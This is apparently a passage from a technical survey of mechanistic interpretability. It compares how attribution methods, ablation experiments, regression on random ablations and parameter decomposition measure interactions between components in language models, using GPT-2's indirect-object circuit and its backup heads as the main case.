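Hanna and colleagues found that more accurate estimates, the usual explanation, do not explain why EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP. Compared with the measured single-edge effects, the two methods' errors differed by only a tiny fraction of their size. EAP's ranking of all edges was even closer to the measured ranking. But EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges, and its scores had a higher linear correlation with the measured effects, above 0.8 on every task. Most edges hardly matter to the behaviour, so a method can misorder thousands of them without harming the circuit.

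Exact scores do not guarantee a good circuit either. Mueller and colleagues ranked edges by their measured single effects where this was computationally feasible. This gave the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2, 2.30, but for IOI in Qwen its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the two versions of integrated gradients. On the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28, below the 0.5 expected by chance. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the shortfall. They also point out that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. However, a learned-mask method that considers many edges at once was not the top performer either.

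Inaccurate scores can identify a circuit that exact scores miss. Suppose we add two components that nothing downstream reads to the running example. The exact single effects are then 0, 0, 0 and 0, which give no reason to keep either useful component. Averaging the gradients from the two ends gives ½, 1, 0 and 0. The sum of these scores overstates the joint effect by half, but keeping only the top-ranked component gives a fully faithful circuit. Multiplying all four scores by ten would make the estimate of the joint effect far worse without changing the circuit.

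That circuit contains only component 2, although component 1 could take over if component 2 were missing. A circuit is complete if it leaves out no important component, and Hanna and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness. Completeness of credits is a different property, and a high faithfulness score establishes neither kind of completeness.

Errors that don't matter when ranking edges can add up to a large error when the scores are summed. A circuit of 500 edges in GPT-2 small leaves out about 32,000 others. If the score of each omitted edge were too high by 0.0001, their total would be too high by 3.2. On IOI, corrupting the whole prompt lowers the logit difference by only 3.77, so the summed scores could predict that ablating those edges would destroy most of the behaviour even if it had no effect.

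## How large are the interactions measured in language models?

Three 2026 studies measured interactions between components of trained language models, and all three used indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small for at least part of their work. In this task, the model should complete the sentence about John and the bottle of milk with "Mary". The output measure is again the logit difference between the two names (the margin).

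### The circuit and its backups

Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in 2023 and assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to it. Heads are labeled by layer and position within the layer, both counted from 0, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9. Nine heads in layers 0 to 6 detect that John's name occurs twice and pass this information to four S-inhibition heads, which reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. Three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower that name's output score.

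Wang and colleagues called the other eight heads backup name movers. When they ablated the three name movers together, the model kept most of its margin because other heads then contributed more to the right answer. They chose the eight from among these heads, using a cut-off they called arbitrary, and found that only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

Researchers call this partial survival "self-repair". Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar effect between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream after an ablation, and part to MLP neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every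 Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that all these researchers ablated something and then looked for components that had changed. This method compares two states of the network but doesn't show what happens between them.

### Noising and denoising

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect by noising and by denoising on 1,000 IOI prompts. They paired each prompt with a corrupted one that replaced all the names and repeated none of them, so it had no correct answer. Noising gives a head's effect when it is restored last, which is its single effect, and denoising gives its effect when it is restored first. The second difference is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

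A game with only two players, the head and everything that bypasses it, has no other restoration orders. The head's Shapley value is therefore

½(noising + denoising),

exactly midway between the two scores.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Second difference | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
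| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | Repeated-name detection | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 0.55 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | −1.43 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising, restoring 2.575 logits by itself, but twelfth by noising, because removing it from the intact model loses only 0.294 logits. L8H6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising, because it steers later heads away from a repeated name, which has no effect when the prompt doesn't repeat one. For heads like these, the interaction is about as large as the effect being measured.

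Ranking heads by midpoint places both L9H9 and L8H6 near the top, but a head's midpoint is not its Shapley value among all 144 heads. Each midpoint comes from a different two-player game in which the second player contains the rest of the network, so the midpoints may not add up to the joint effect. The figures are also averages over very different prompts, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompts exceeds the absolute value of its mean.

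### When the two measurements agree

The curvature bound proved by Vaidvanathan and colleagues (described earlier) implies that the maximum possible interaction shrinks as the two prompts become more similar. If the later layers act linearly over the range between the prompts, the interaction is zero, no matter how much the prompts differ. The largest curvature in a real model is hard to find, so the bound is more useful for explaining patterns in the size of interactions than for predicting specific values.

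The pattern appears in the correlation between two rankings of all the heads, one by noising and one by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the correlation is 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or vice versa. It is 0.603 for a gender-bias task and 0.513 for the task of choosing a later year. For IOI, it is 0.919 if the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, but 0.509 if it replaces all the names. In larger models the rankings can be almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the later-year task in GPT-2 XL.

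The two IOI figures come from the same network and task, so the size of an interaction depends partly on which prompts the experimenter compares. Choosing similar prompts makes the interaction small but can also hide components. A corrupted prompt with the names swapped still repeats a name, so the output of a head that only detects repetition changes little. With this prompt, noising ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help locate the repeated name, outside the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

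### A circuit that costs more than the whole

Interactions between groups of heads can be larger still. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 circuit heads together, the margin fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The smaller ablation lowered the margin more on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the margin by 1.44. Allowing for rounding, their interaction with the circuit is

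3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.52.

The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is present. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output toward the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the margin by 1.08. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two players, their Shapley values are 3.49 and 0.18. The value of 0.18 makes the other heads look almost irrelevant, although removing them can change the margin by more than a logit in either direction.

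Within the circuit, the single effects of the 26 heads sum to 5.66, so their interactions total only about −0.9. This total is small because much larger positive and negative terms cancel. The 36 pairs that join an S-inhibition head to one of the nine earlier heads all have negative interactions, as expected for components in series. These range from −0.004 to −0.503 and average only −0.10, but they sum to −3.49. The eight pairs that join an S-inhibition head to a negative name mover all have positive interactions, which sum to +2.62. The total also includes the circuit's other 281 pairs and the interactions among three or more heads.

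The eight positive pairs show that not every positive interaction indicates redundancy. Ablating L8H6 halves the harm done by L10H7, changing its single effect from −1.25 to −0.62. L10H7 does less harm because the correct answer it opposes is now weaker, not because either head replaces the other.

### Removing the name movers with their backups

Gong and colleagues looked for redundancy by setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero, then those of the eight backups, then those of all eleven. Before any ablation, the margin was 2.57.

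| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

The joint effect of all eleven components is almost twice the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues report that the effects were approximately additive for random sets of the same size, but they don't give a figure.

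Neither group shows much interaction within itself. Nearly all of the interaction comes from terms that include at least one name mover and at least one backup, which sum to 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The average effect of ablating one backup rises from 0.046 in the intact model to 0.102 once the name movers are gone, so terms with exactly one backup contribute about 0.45 across the eight backups. The remaining 0.27 must come from terms with a name mover and two or more backups, so the backups partly compensate for one another as well.

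### Conditional co-ablation

These measurements relied on a list of backups that Wang and colleagues had already compiled. Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation to find backups without such a list. The experimenter supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers, and scores every other head u by

growth(u) = E(effect of u with S ablated) − E(effect of u with S intact).

The effect of u is the change in the next-token logits when u is ablated. E measures the size of this change as its variance across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that shifts every logit equally has size zero because it doesn't change the probabilities. A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is, and a backup scores high because its effect grows.

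With 141 candidate heads, the method needs 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run, and no gradients. Gong and colleagues used 96 prompts and measured how often a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head, where chance would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model, a variant of attribution patching, scored 0.665. Summing only the pair interactions between each candidate and the name movers scored 0.927 but needed twice as many runs, so the higher-order terms hardly affect the ranking.

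The researchers ran several controls to find what affects the score. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, which shows that much of the score depends on comparing the two states. The researchers also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how much they changed the output. Using the best 16 matches as the primary set gave an average score of 0.40. Restricting the candidates to layers 9 to 11, where all the backups lie, still gave 0.909. When the researchers froze the scaling in layer normalisation at its intact values, the score rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, so rescaling is not the main source of that growth.

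The score of 0.941 slightly overstates how well conditional co-ablation works. The method's top eight heads include only four of the eight documented backups, and correlating each head's activity with that of the name movers, without any ablation, scored 0.93. Experimenters can also test a selected set of heads by ablating the name movers while holding the set at its intact outputs, which prevents it from responding. This caused a further loss of 0.90 logits for the eight heads that conditional co-ablation picked, compared with 0.27 for random heads. The loss was 0.57 for the documented backups, so the method also found heads outside the original list that help with the repair.

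There is less evidence from other models because nobody has labelled their backup heads. In eight of these models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by the method. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times that from ablating ten random heads instead. The attribution-patching variant did slightly better, averaging 6.9 times across model families compared with 6.7. In eleven of twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, growth correlated positively with the repair carried by individual heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

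### Changing the dose

Ahmad and colleagues measured the effects of partial as well as full ablation. They asked versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge factual statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers called the core, accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

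If the core's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

μ + ½λ(a − a′), where μ = ½(a + a′).

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core carries no information about which statement it is reading, and −1 when it has its partner's value. At each dose they swapped the activation of one later neuron, or of another direction in the weights, for the value it takes on the partner statement. The fall in the margin between the right and wrong verdicts is that direction's contribution at that dose. They then fitted a straight line,

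contribution = own + γλ.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions "counterweights" and the other 16 "relays". They fitted the lines at doses of −1, 0 and 1 and then tested them at −½ and ½. The typical error was 9 per cent of the range of a direction's contribution, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

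A straight line suggests that the interaction between the core and a later direction is roughly constant over the tested range. This is an inference from the results, and it needs a translation from doses to strengths. The core's strength is m = (1 + λ)/2, so the direction's contribution becomes

(own − γ) + 2γm.

If the later direction switches between two fixed states, the slope 2γ is the mixed derivative of the output, averaged over that direction's strength. A straight line means that this average is the same at every strength of the core, so half of the interaction has appeared when the core is at half strength. In the experiment, the later direction's replacement value also changes with the dose, so this interpretation is only approximate.

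The other two studies support the inference with different interventions. As Gong and colleagues scaled down the three name movers in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that, for each of six IOI heads, the interaction with the rest of the model grew about linearly as they moved the head's output towards its corrupted value.

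If the mixed derivative were constant in both strengths, the straight path and the Shapley value would divide the pair's interaction equally and agree. Changing the dose of one component can't establish this, as the running example, min(1, m₁ + 2m₂), shows. When we vary component 1, the contribution of component 2 is

min(1, m₁ + 2) − min(1, m₁) = 1 − m₁,

which is a perfect straight line. When we vary component 2, the contribution of component 1 is 1 − min(1, 2m₂), which falls to 0 at half strength and stays there. An experimenter who tried only the first test would mistake the function for an OR and expect equal credits on the straight path, where the correct credits are 1/3 and 2/3. Each member of the pair needs its own dose experiment.

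The linear fit's success in predicting the response at doses of −½ and ½ shows that the response is smooth, not that it is exactly linear, because these doses lie between those used for the fit. A quadratic predicted them better, although adding a quadratic term changed the slopes by no more than 2.5 per cent. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. The experiment covered only one task and one answer position. The researchers chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so other directions may behave differently.

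Ordinary ablations can also fall outside the range where the linear fit holds. Setting the core to a value v is a dose of 2(v − μ)/(a − a′). If a neuron's activation is 1.2 on one statement and 0.8 on its partner, zero ablation is a dose of −5, well past the partner's value at −1. On IOI, replacing L9H6 with its mean gave a dose outside the range −1 to 1 for 40 per cent of the prompt pairs, compared with 8 per cent for L9H9.

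### Do the backups interact with the name movers?

The studies appear to conflict on this point. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did nearly twice the expected damage. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their dose experiment on IOI, using L9H6 and L9H9 as the core, and the slopes they measured give a third result.

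| Head | Role | Change in effect when the name movers are ablated | Slope γ in the dose experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 | Backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | Backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 | Backup | +0.10 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| L11H9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| L10H1 | Backup | +0.02 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.02 | −0.018 |

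The middle column comes from Vaidvanathan and colleagues and the last from Ahmad and colleagues. A negative slope corresponds to a positive change, because the contribution rises as the dose falls. The sizes aren't directly comparable, since the two studies used different corrupted prompts and the dose experiment left out the third name mover. But the heads fall in much the same order in both columns, with L10H7 far ahead, L11H2 and L10H2 next, and little or nothing for L10H1 and L10H10.

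The available evidence suggests that the conflict doesn't come from the choice of replacement value, although Gong and colleagues used zeros and Vaidvanathan and colleagues used outputs from corrupted prompts. When Gong and colleagues repeated conditional co-ablation with means, outputs from other prompts and random values, its score stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. On the later-year task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the six pair interactions among the first four MLPs with both means and outputs from corrupted prompts. Every sign stayed the same, and no value changed by more than 0.05. Neither check settles the matter, because the first concerns a ranking based on all the logits and the second didn't include zeros. Measuring the joint effect of the eleven heads with outputs from corrupted prompts would be a direct test.

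A simpler explanation is that the studies report different summaries of similar results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the effects of the eight backups rise by a total of 1.06 when the name movers are removed, with L11H2 and L10H2 accounting for 0.86. Gong and colleagues found a corresponding total of about 0.45. Both studies therefore find that the backups interact with the name movers as a group. Gong and colleagues give only an average for the margin, which is compatible with three backups not interacting at all.

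The size of the interaction also depends on how the output is measured. Conditional co-ablation counts changes in every logit, and for each of the eight backups, less than 1 per cent of the effect's squared size lies along the difference between "Mary" and "John". A head's co-ablation score can therefore grow a lot while its interaction in the margin is close to zero. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by another measure, each head's direct contribution to the two names. This leaves out how later heads respond, which the effects in the table include.

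The same direct contributions suggest that the backups are not the main source of self-repair in this circuit. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the model lost 2.52 logits of direct contribution. The eight backups restored 1.11 of these and the remaining 133 heads restored 1.17. Gong and colleagues don't divide the 1.17 among heads, but L10H7 is the obvious candidate, since it has by far the largest interaction in both columns of the table. McDougall and colleagues found in 2024 that this head suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting "Mary".

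L10H7 also affects the responses measured in other heads. The response of L11H10, the second negative name mover, fell and then rose as the dose increased over the tested range. When Ahmad and colleagues changed L10H7 along with the core, the response became linear and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. The interaction between the core and L11H10 therefore depends on L10H7. This makes it at least a three-way interaction, which pairwise measurements would not reveal.

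Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model, whereas Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that ablation recruits. A straight line is compatible with both accounts, because the second component of an OR contributes 1 − m₁, which is linear, even though it contributes nothing in the intact network. The sign of a head's single effect is more informative. L10H7 and L11H2 harm the task in the intact model, so removing the name movers releases an existing opposition. L10H2 already helps slightly and helps more after the removal, as expected of a backup. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component that stayed inactive until the core had lost much of its strength would count against their account. Component 1 of the running example behaves this way, contributing nothing until component 2 has fallen below half strength.

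## Can sets of components be tested without dividing credit among them?

An experimenter who wants to delete part of a network needs to know whether a set of components can be removed together, and a score for each component may not be enough to decide this. For example, removing either the name movers or their backups alone does little damage, but removing both does a lot. Some methods work with sets directly. Regression on random ablations predicts the output after any chosen set is removed. Parameter decomposition searches for sets whose full or partial removal leaves the output unchanged.

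### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate many random sets of components, record the output each time, and fit a linear rule to the results:

predicted output = b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ,

where each mᵢ is 1 or 0. They then ablate new random sets and compare the rule's predictions with the measured outputs. In their smallest experiment, the components were the 2,306 convolution filters of an image classifier, and each of 50,000 training sets contained a random 10 per cent of them. The output measure was the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

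For new sets of the same size, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the measurements. This fell to 0.70 for sets containing 12.5 per cent of the filters and 0.68 for sets containing 15 per cent. In a larger classifier with 22,720 filters, the regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 when 5 per cent of the filters were ablated, compared with only 0.34 for adding up single effects. Two methods based on integrated gradients had low correlations in all three image models tested.

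Regression does better than single effects partly because it measures each component in networks where other components are missing. If the experimenter keeps each component independently with probability p, the best-fitting wᵢ is the average effect of restoring component i when each of the others is kept with probability p. This average is the slope of the multilinear extension at one point on its diagonal, whereas the Shapley value averages that slope over all values of p. When components interact, the coefficients therefore depend on how much of the network the experimenter ablates.

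For the running example, min(1, m₁ + 2m₂), ablating each component a tenth of the time gives both a coefficient of 0.1. Their sum predicts a fall of 0.2 when both are ablated, but the real fall is 1. Ablating each component half the time gives coefficients of 0.5, which correctly predict the joint fall but also predict a fall of 0.5 when either component is ablated alone, where the real fall is 0.

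The small drop from 0.74 to 0.68 is encouraging, but there can be a large interaction even when the correlation is high. Suppose that every pair of components has the same interaction. Sets of the same size contain the same number of pairs, so the interactions change the output by the same amount for each set. The predictions could then correlate perfectly with the measurements within each size, even if the joint effect of the whole network were twice the sum of the single effects.

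Using sets that are all the same size also leaves the sum of the coefficients undetermined. If we add 1 to every coefficient and subtract the number of surviving components from b, the predictions for sets of that size don't change. The data do determine the differences between coefficients, which is enough to rank components, but the coefficients can't be read as shares of a joint effect.

Shah and colleagues used the rankings to choose sets of components, then measured the effect of ablating each set. Ablating eight of the 22,720 filters in the larger classifier lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent without lowering its overall accuracy. In a face classifier, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately from 47 to 85 per cent, though overall accuracy fell by 5 per cent. These measurements include every interaction within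 the ablated set, so they are sound evidence about that set even if the linear rule used to choose it is wrong.

### Requiring the output to stay the same

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) look for parts of a network that can be weakened by any amount without changing the output, rather than trying to predict how much the output changes. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces instead of assuming that heads or neurons are the right parts. Each piece reads one direction in the matrix's input and writes to one direction in its output. A matrix can have more pieces than its rank, and training makes the pieces add up to the original matrix as closely as possible.

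On each input, every piece i has a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 0 should be completely removable, and a piece with an importance of 1 must stay intact. SPD tests this by multiplying each piece by a random mask,

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ,

where rᵢ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the mask lies between gᵢ and 1. Training penalises any difference between the masked model's output and the original output. It also penalises high importances, because otherwise the method could pass its own test by setting them all to 1. Measuring the importance of every piece on every input would take too long, so small trained networks predict it.

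The masks are component strengths, and the permitted masks fill a box inside the cube of possible strengths. One corner of the box is the intact network, and at the opposite corner every component's strength is reduced to its importance. SPD requires the output to be the same throughout this box.

The usual faithfulness test for a circuit checks only one corner, where everything outside the circuit is ablated. Consider

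f = 1 + m₁ − m₂.

Ablating both components leaves the output at 1, so neither is needed according to the usual test. But ablating only component 1 changes the output to 0, and ablating only component 2 changes it to 2. The box condition also covers these cases, so the claim that both components are removable fails it.

If the output is constant over the box, the removable pieces do not interact there. Let R be the set of pieces with an importance of 0, and keep all the others intact. Every joint effect D(A) is then 0 for every set A within R. The interaction I(T) adds and subtracts these joint effects, so it is also 0 for every T within R. The derivatives with respect to these pieces' strengths are 0 throughout the box, so each piece receives a credit of 0 on every path from the intact network to the one without R. Bushnaq and colleagues state their condition in nearly these terms, requiring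 the same output along all monotonic curves between the two networks.

A trained model will satisfy the condition only approximately. If the output stays within ε of its intact value, any set of removable pieces has a joint effect of at most ε, however many pieces it contains. An individual interaction can be larger. A k-way interaction combines 2ᵏ − 1 joint effects, so it can be as large as (2ᵏ − 1)ε if other terms cancel it. The bound on the joint effect is the useful one for deciding whether the set can be removed.

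This argument does not limit interactions between removable pieces and kept pieces. A backup can have an importance of 0 because the piece it backs up is always present. To find the backup, the experimenter has to ablate the kept piece too, as in conditional co-ablation.

### Why importance is not a share of credit

For the running example, suppose we want the lowest total importance that keeps the output at 1. The output never falls as a strength rises, so its lowest value in the box occurs when both strengths equal their importances. The condition is therefore

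g₁ + 2g₂ ≥ 1,

and the smallest total is at (0, ½). Component 1 can be removed completely and component 2 can be turned down to half strength.

Keeping only component 1, with importances of (1, 0), would also keep the output at 1. Component 1 has an importance of 0 in the best solution only because component 2 keeps the output at 1 with less total strength. The Shapley value and the straight path both give component 1 some of the credit.

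Importances also need not sum to the joint effect. Here they sum to ½, but the joint effect is 1. Multiplying f by ten would raise the joint effect to 10 and leave the importances at (0, ½). For an AND with an output of 1, both importances are 1, so their sum is twice the joint effect. An importance measures how far a piece can be turned down, given what else the solution keeps.

The answer also depends on the penalty, which in SPD is the sum of gᵢᵖ for some positive exponent p. With p = 2, the best importances in the running example are (0.2, 0.4), which keep both components at reduced strength. With p at or below 1, they are (0, ½). As p approaches 0, the penalty approaches the number of components with non-zero importance, so (0, ½) has almost no advantage over (1, 0).

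### What random masks miss

SPD can't test every point in the box, so it samples random masks. This works well in the running example. If both importances were wrongly set to 0, a quarter of random masks would bring the output below 1, and training would correct the error.

When there are many pieces, random masks almost never remove nearly everything. If 1,200 removable pieces have independent masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each mask has mean ½ and variance 1/12, so their total has mean 600 and standard deviation √(1,200/12) = 10. The total falls below 550 about once in 3.5 million draws. Removing at least 90 per cent of the strength requires a total of 120 or less, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

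Suppose the output is

f = min(1, (m₁ + … + m₁₂₀₀)/100).

Any 100 intact pieces are enough to produce the full output. Random masks supply about 600 units of strength, six times the 100 required, so the output stays at 1 in any feasible number of random tests. SPD would therefore classify all 1,200 pieces as removable, although removing them all would bring the output to 0.

Random masks can also miss the damage caused by removing a particular half of the pieces. Suppose 600 pieces each add 0.01 to the output and the other 600 each subtract 0.01. A random mask typically changes the output by about 0.1, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Removing only the 600 pieces that subtract raises the output by 6.

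### Searching for harmful masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which keeps the random masks but adds an adversary that searches the box for the masks that change the output most. The adversary computes the gradient of the output error with respect to each rᵢ, moves the values in the direction that increases the error, and clips them to between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to keep the error low under these masks too.

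Searching from scratch on every training batch would be slow, so the adversary keeps its values between batches and updates them three times per step. For evaluation, it starts from scratch and must use the same values for every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit a chance effect in a single text.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. On average, 205 pieces had non-zero importance at each token position.

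They also trained a decomposition with only random masks and otherwise identical settings. It did much worse when the values of r were small, a region near complete removal that uniform sampling almost never reaches. They report that, without adversarial training, the adversary could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

But adversarial training did not make the output constant over the box. The next table gives the model's cross-entropy, a measure of error in predicting the next token, on new text.

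| Masks | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces intact | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Pieces with zero importance removed, others intact | 2.94 |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 takes the model back to a level the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute, so removing every supposedly unneeded piece undoes a good deal of what the model learned.

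The adversary does far more damage, even though its masks weaken components only within the limits set by their importances. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer searches found masks that made the model confidently wrong.

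The proof that removable pieces don't interact therefore doesn't apply to this model, because its premise is far from true here. The results support the weaker claim that typical partial ablations of the removable pieces do little damage. This is useful for planning an ordinary edit, but it can't establish that two pieces are independent.

### Six pieces or 150

The choice of masks greatly affects the size of the circuits VPD finds. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues held the pieces fixed and searched for new importances that preserved this one prediction, first checking only the corner where masks equal the importances, then using random and adversarial masks. The last three columns give the probability of "her".

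| Masks used in the search | Pieces kept | Masks equal to importances | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit passes the usual faithfulness test and is easy to read. One route through it carries the information that a princess is female, and another detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. When "princess" is changed to "lady", the circuit still gives "her" a probability of 0.895. But the adversary can almost eliminate the prediction by weakening only pieces outside the circuit. A search using only random masks kept 14 pieces, and the resulting circuit failed in the same way.

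Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small circuit is sufficient for the prediction but does not faithfully describe how the model makes it. They think the same problem affects a large fraction of published work on circuits. Their example gives good reason to treat sufficiency at one corner as weak evidence of faithfulness. However, they show the contrast on only a few short prompts in one small model, so it is uncertain how common it is elsewhere.

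Keeping only the six pieces raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 in the intact model to 0.895, which is a simpler sign that the other pieces matter. Presumably some of them support other continuations.

The 150-piece circuit doesn't meet the box condition either, since the probability of "her" ranges from 0.443 to 1.000 inside its box. This is partly because the search favors a high probability for "her", whether or not it matches the model's 0.586. The search tests whether the circuit still predicts "her", so it can treat a piece that lowers that probability as removable. Pieces outside this circuit may still have substantial effects and interact with one another.

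### Gradients and interactions among the kept pieces

Finding a set of pieces doesn't explain how they work together. To draw the connections within a circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues go back to gradients. The score for a connection from piece i to piece j is

(∂aⱼ/∂aᵢ) · aᵢ · gᵢ,

where a is a piece's activation, the amount of its input direction that is present. They block gradients from flowing through any other piece, so the score counts only the direct influence of i on j.

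These scores have the weaknesses of any gradient taken at one point, and one number can't describe how two pieces combine. The researchers acknowledge both limits and describe the resulting graphs as pictures of information flow that can't reproduce the model's computation. They checked one of the strongest connections by removing from the whole model the piece that contributes most directly to "her", which changed the model's top prediction to "his".

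The box condition doesn't help here because it concerns the pieces that can be removed. The 205 pieces that matter at a typical position form 20,910 pairs, and the two pieces in any pair can interact.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to estimate such interactions within MLPs. Two pieces score high if they feed the same neurons and are often strongly active together, and scores are scaled so that a piece scores 1 with itself. Most scores between pieces were far below 1. Many of the high scores either were between pieces that the team had already grouped together because they tended to be important at the same time, or involved a few pieces that interact with almost everything. One of the four layers had many more high scores than the others.

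The researchers call this measure crude, and it differs greatly from the second difference used to measure interaction between heads. Two pieces that feed a neuron whose response is linear over the relevant range will score highly without interacting. The measure also ignores effects on the output and pieces that affect each other through later layers. The low scores are a reason to think that the interactions could be simple enough to study, but they don't measure how large those interactions are.

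### The cost and the limits of the search

Regression on random ablations needs only forward passes, but it needs many. Shah and colleagues used 200,000 sets for a vision transformer with 82,944 components. VPD requires training a new decomposition for each model. For the 67-million-parameter model, this took 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. An eight-layer transformer predicts the importances, and its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. VPD hasn't yet been scaled to the models that most people use.

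A harmful mask may exist even if an adversary doesn't find one. Gradient search can get stuck, and the rise in divergence from 0.83 to 40.2 shows how much a short search can mislead. In the example with 1,200 pieces and a ceiling, a search that starts from random masks would fail because every derivative is 0 at a total strength of 600. A single run with every removable piece set to zero would reveal the problem, so it makes sense to check that case separately.

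A perfect adversary would be too strong, because trained networks may contain many circuits that are idle on a given input but still add a little positive or negative noise. It could remove all the negative noise and keep the positive, as in the example where the output rose by 6. Every idle circuit would then seem important, and the decomposition would no longer simplify anything. The adversary therefore has to use the same masks for a whole batch, which directs it toward faults that recur across texts.

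Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which inputs. For instance, an experimenter who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology needs its other abilities to survive that removal and similar ones, and can measure this directly. Claiming that two circuits can be combined requires more robustness. If each circuit keeps its prediction under every mask of the remaining pieces, their union will produce both predictions. Testing each circuit only with everything else removed does not guarantee this, because the pieces added by the other circuit could interfere with it.

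The pieces also vary between training runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece to its nearest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.28. Identical pieces would score 1, and untrained pieces scored 0.01. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. An importance of 0 therefore applies to one piece in one decomposition, and another run may divide the same weights without producing a matching piece.
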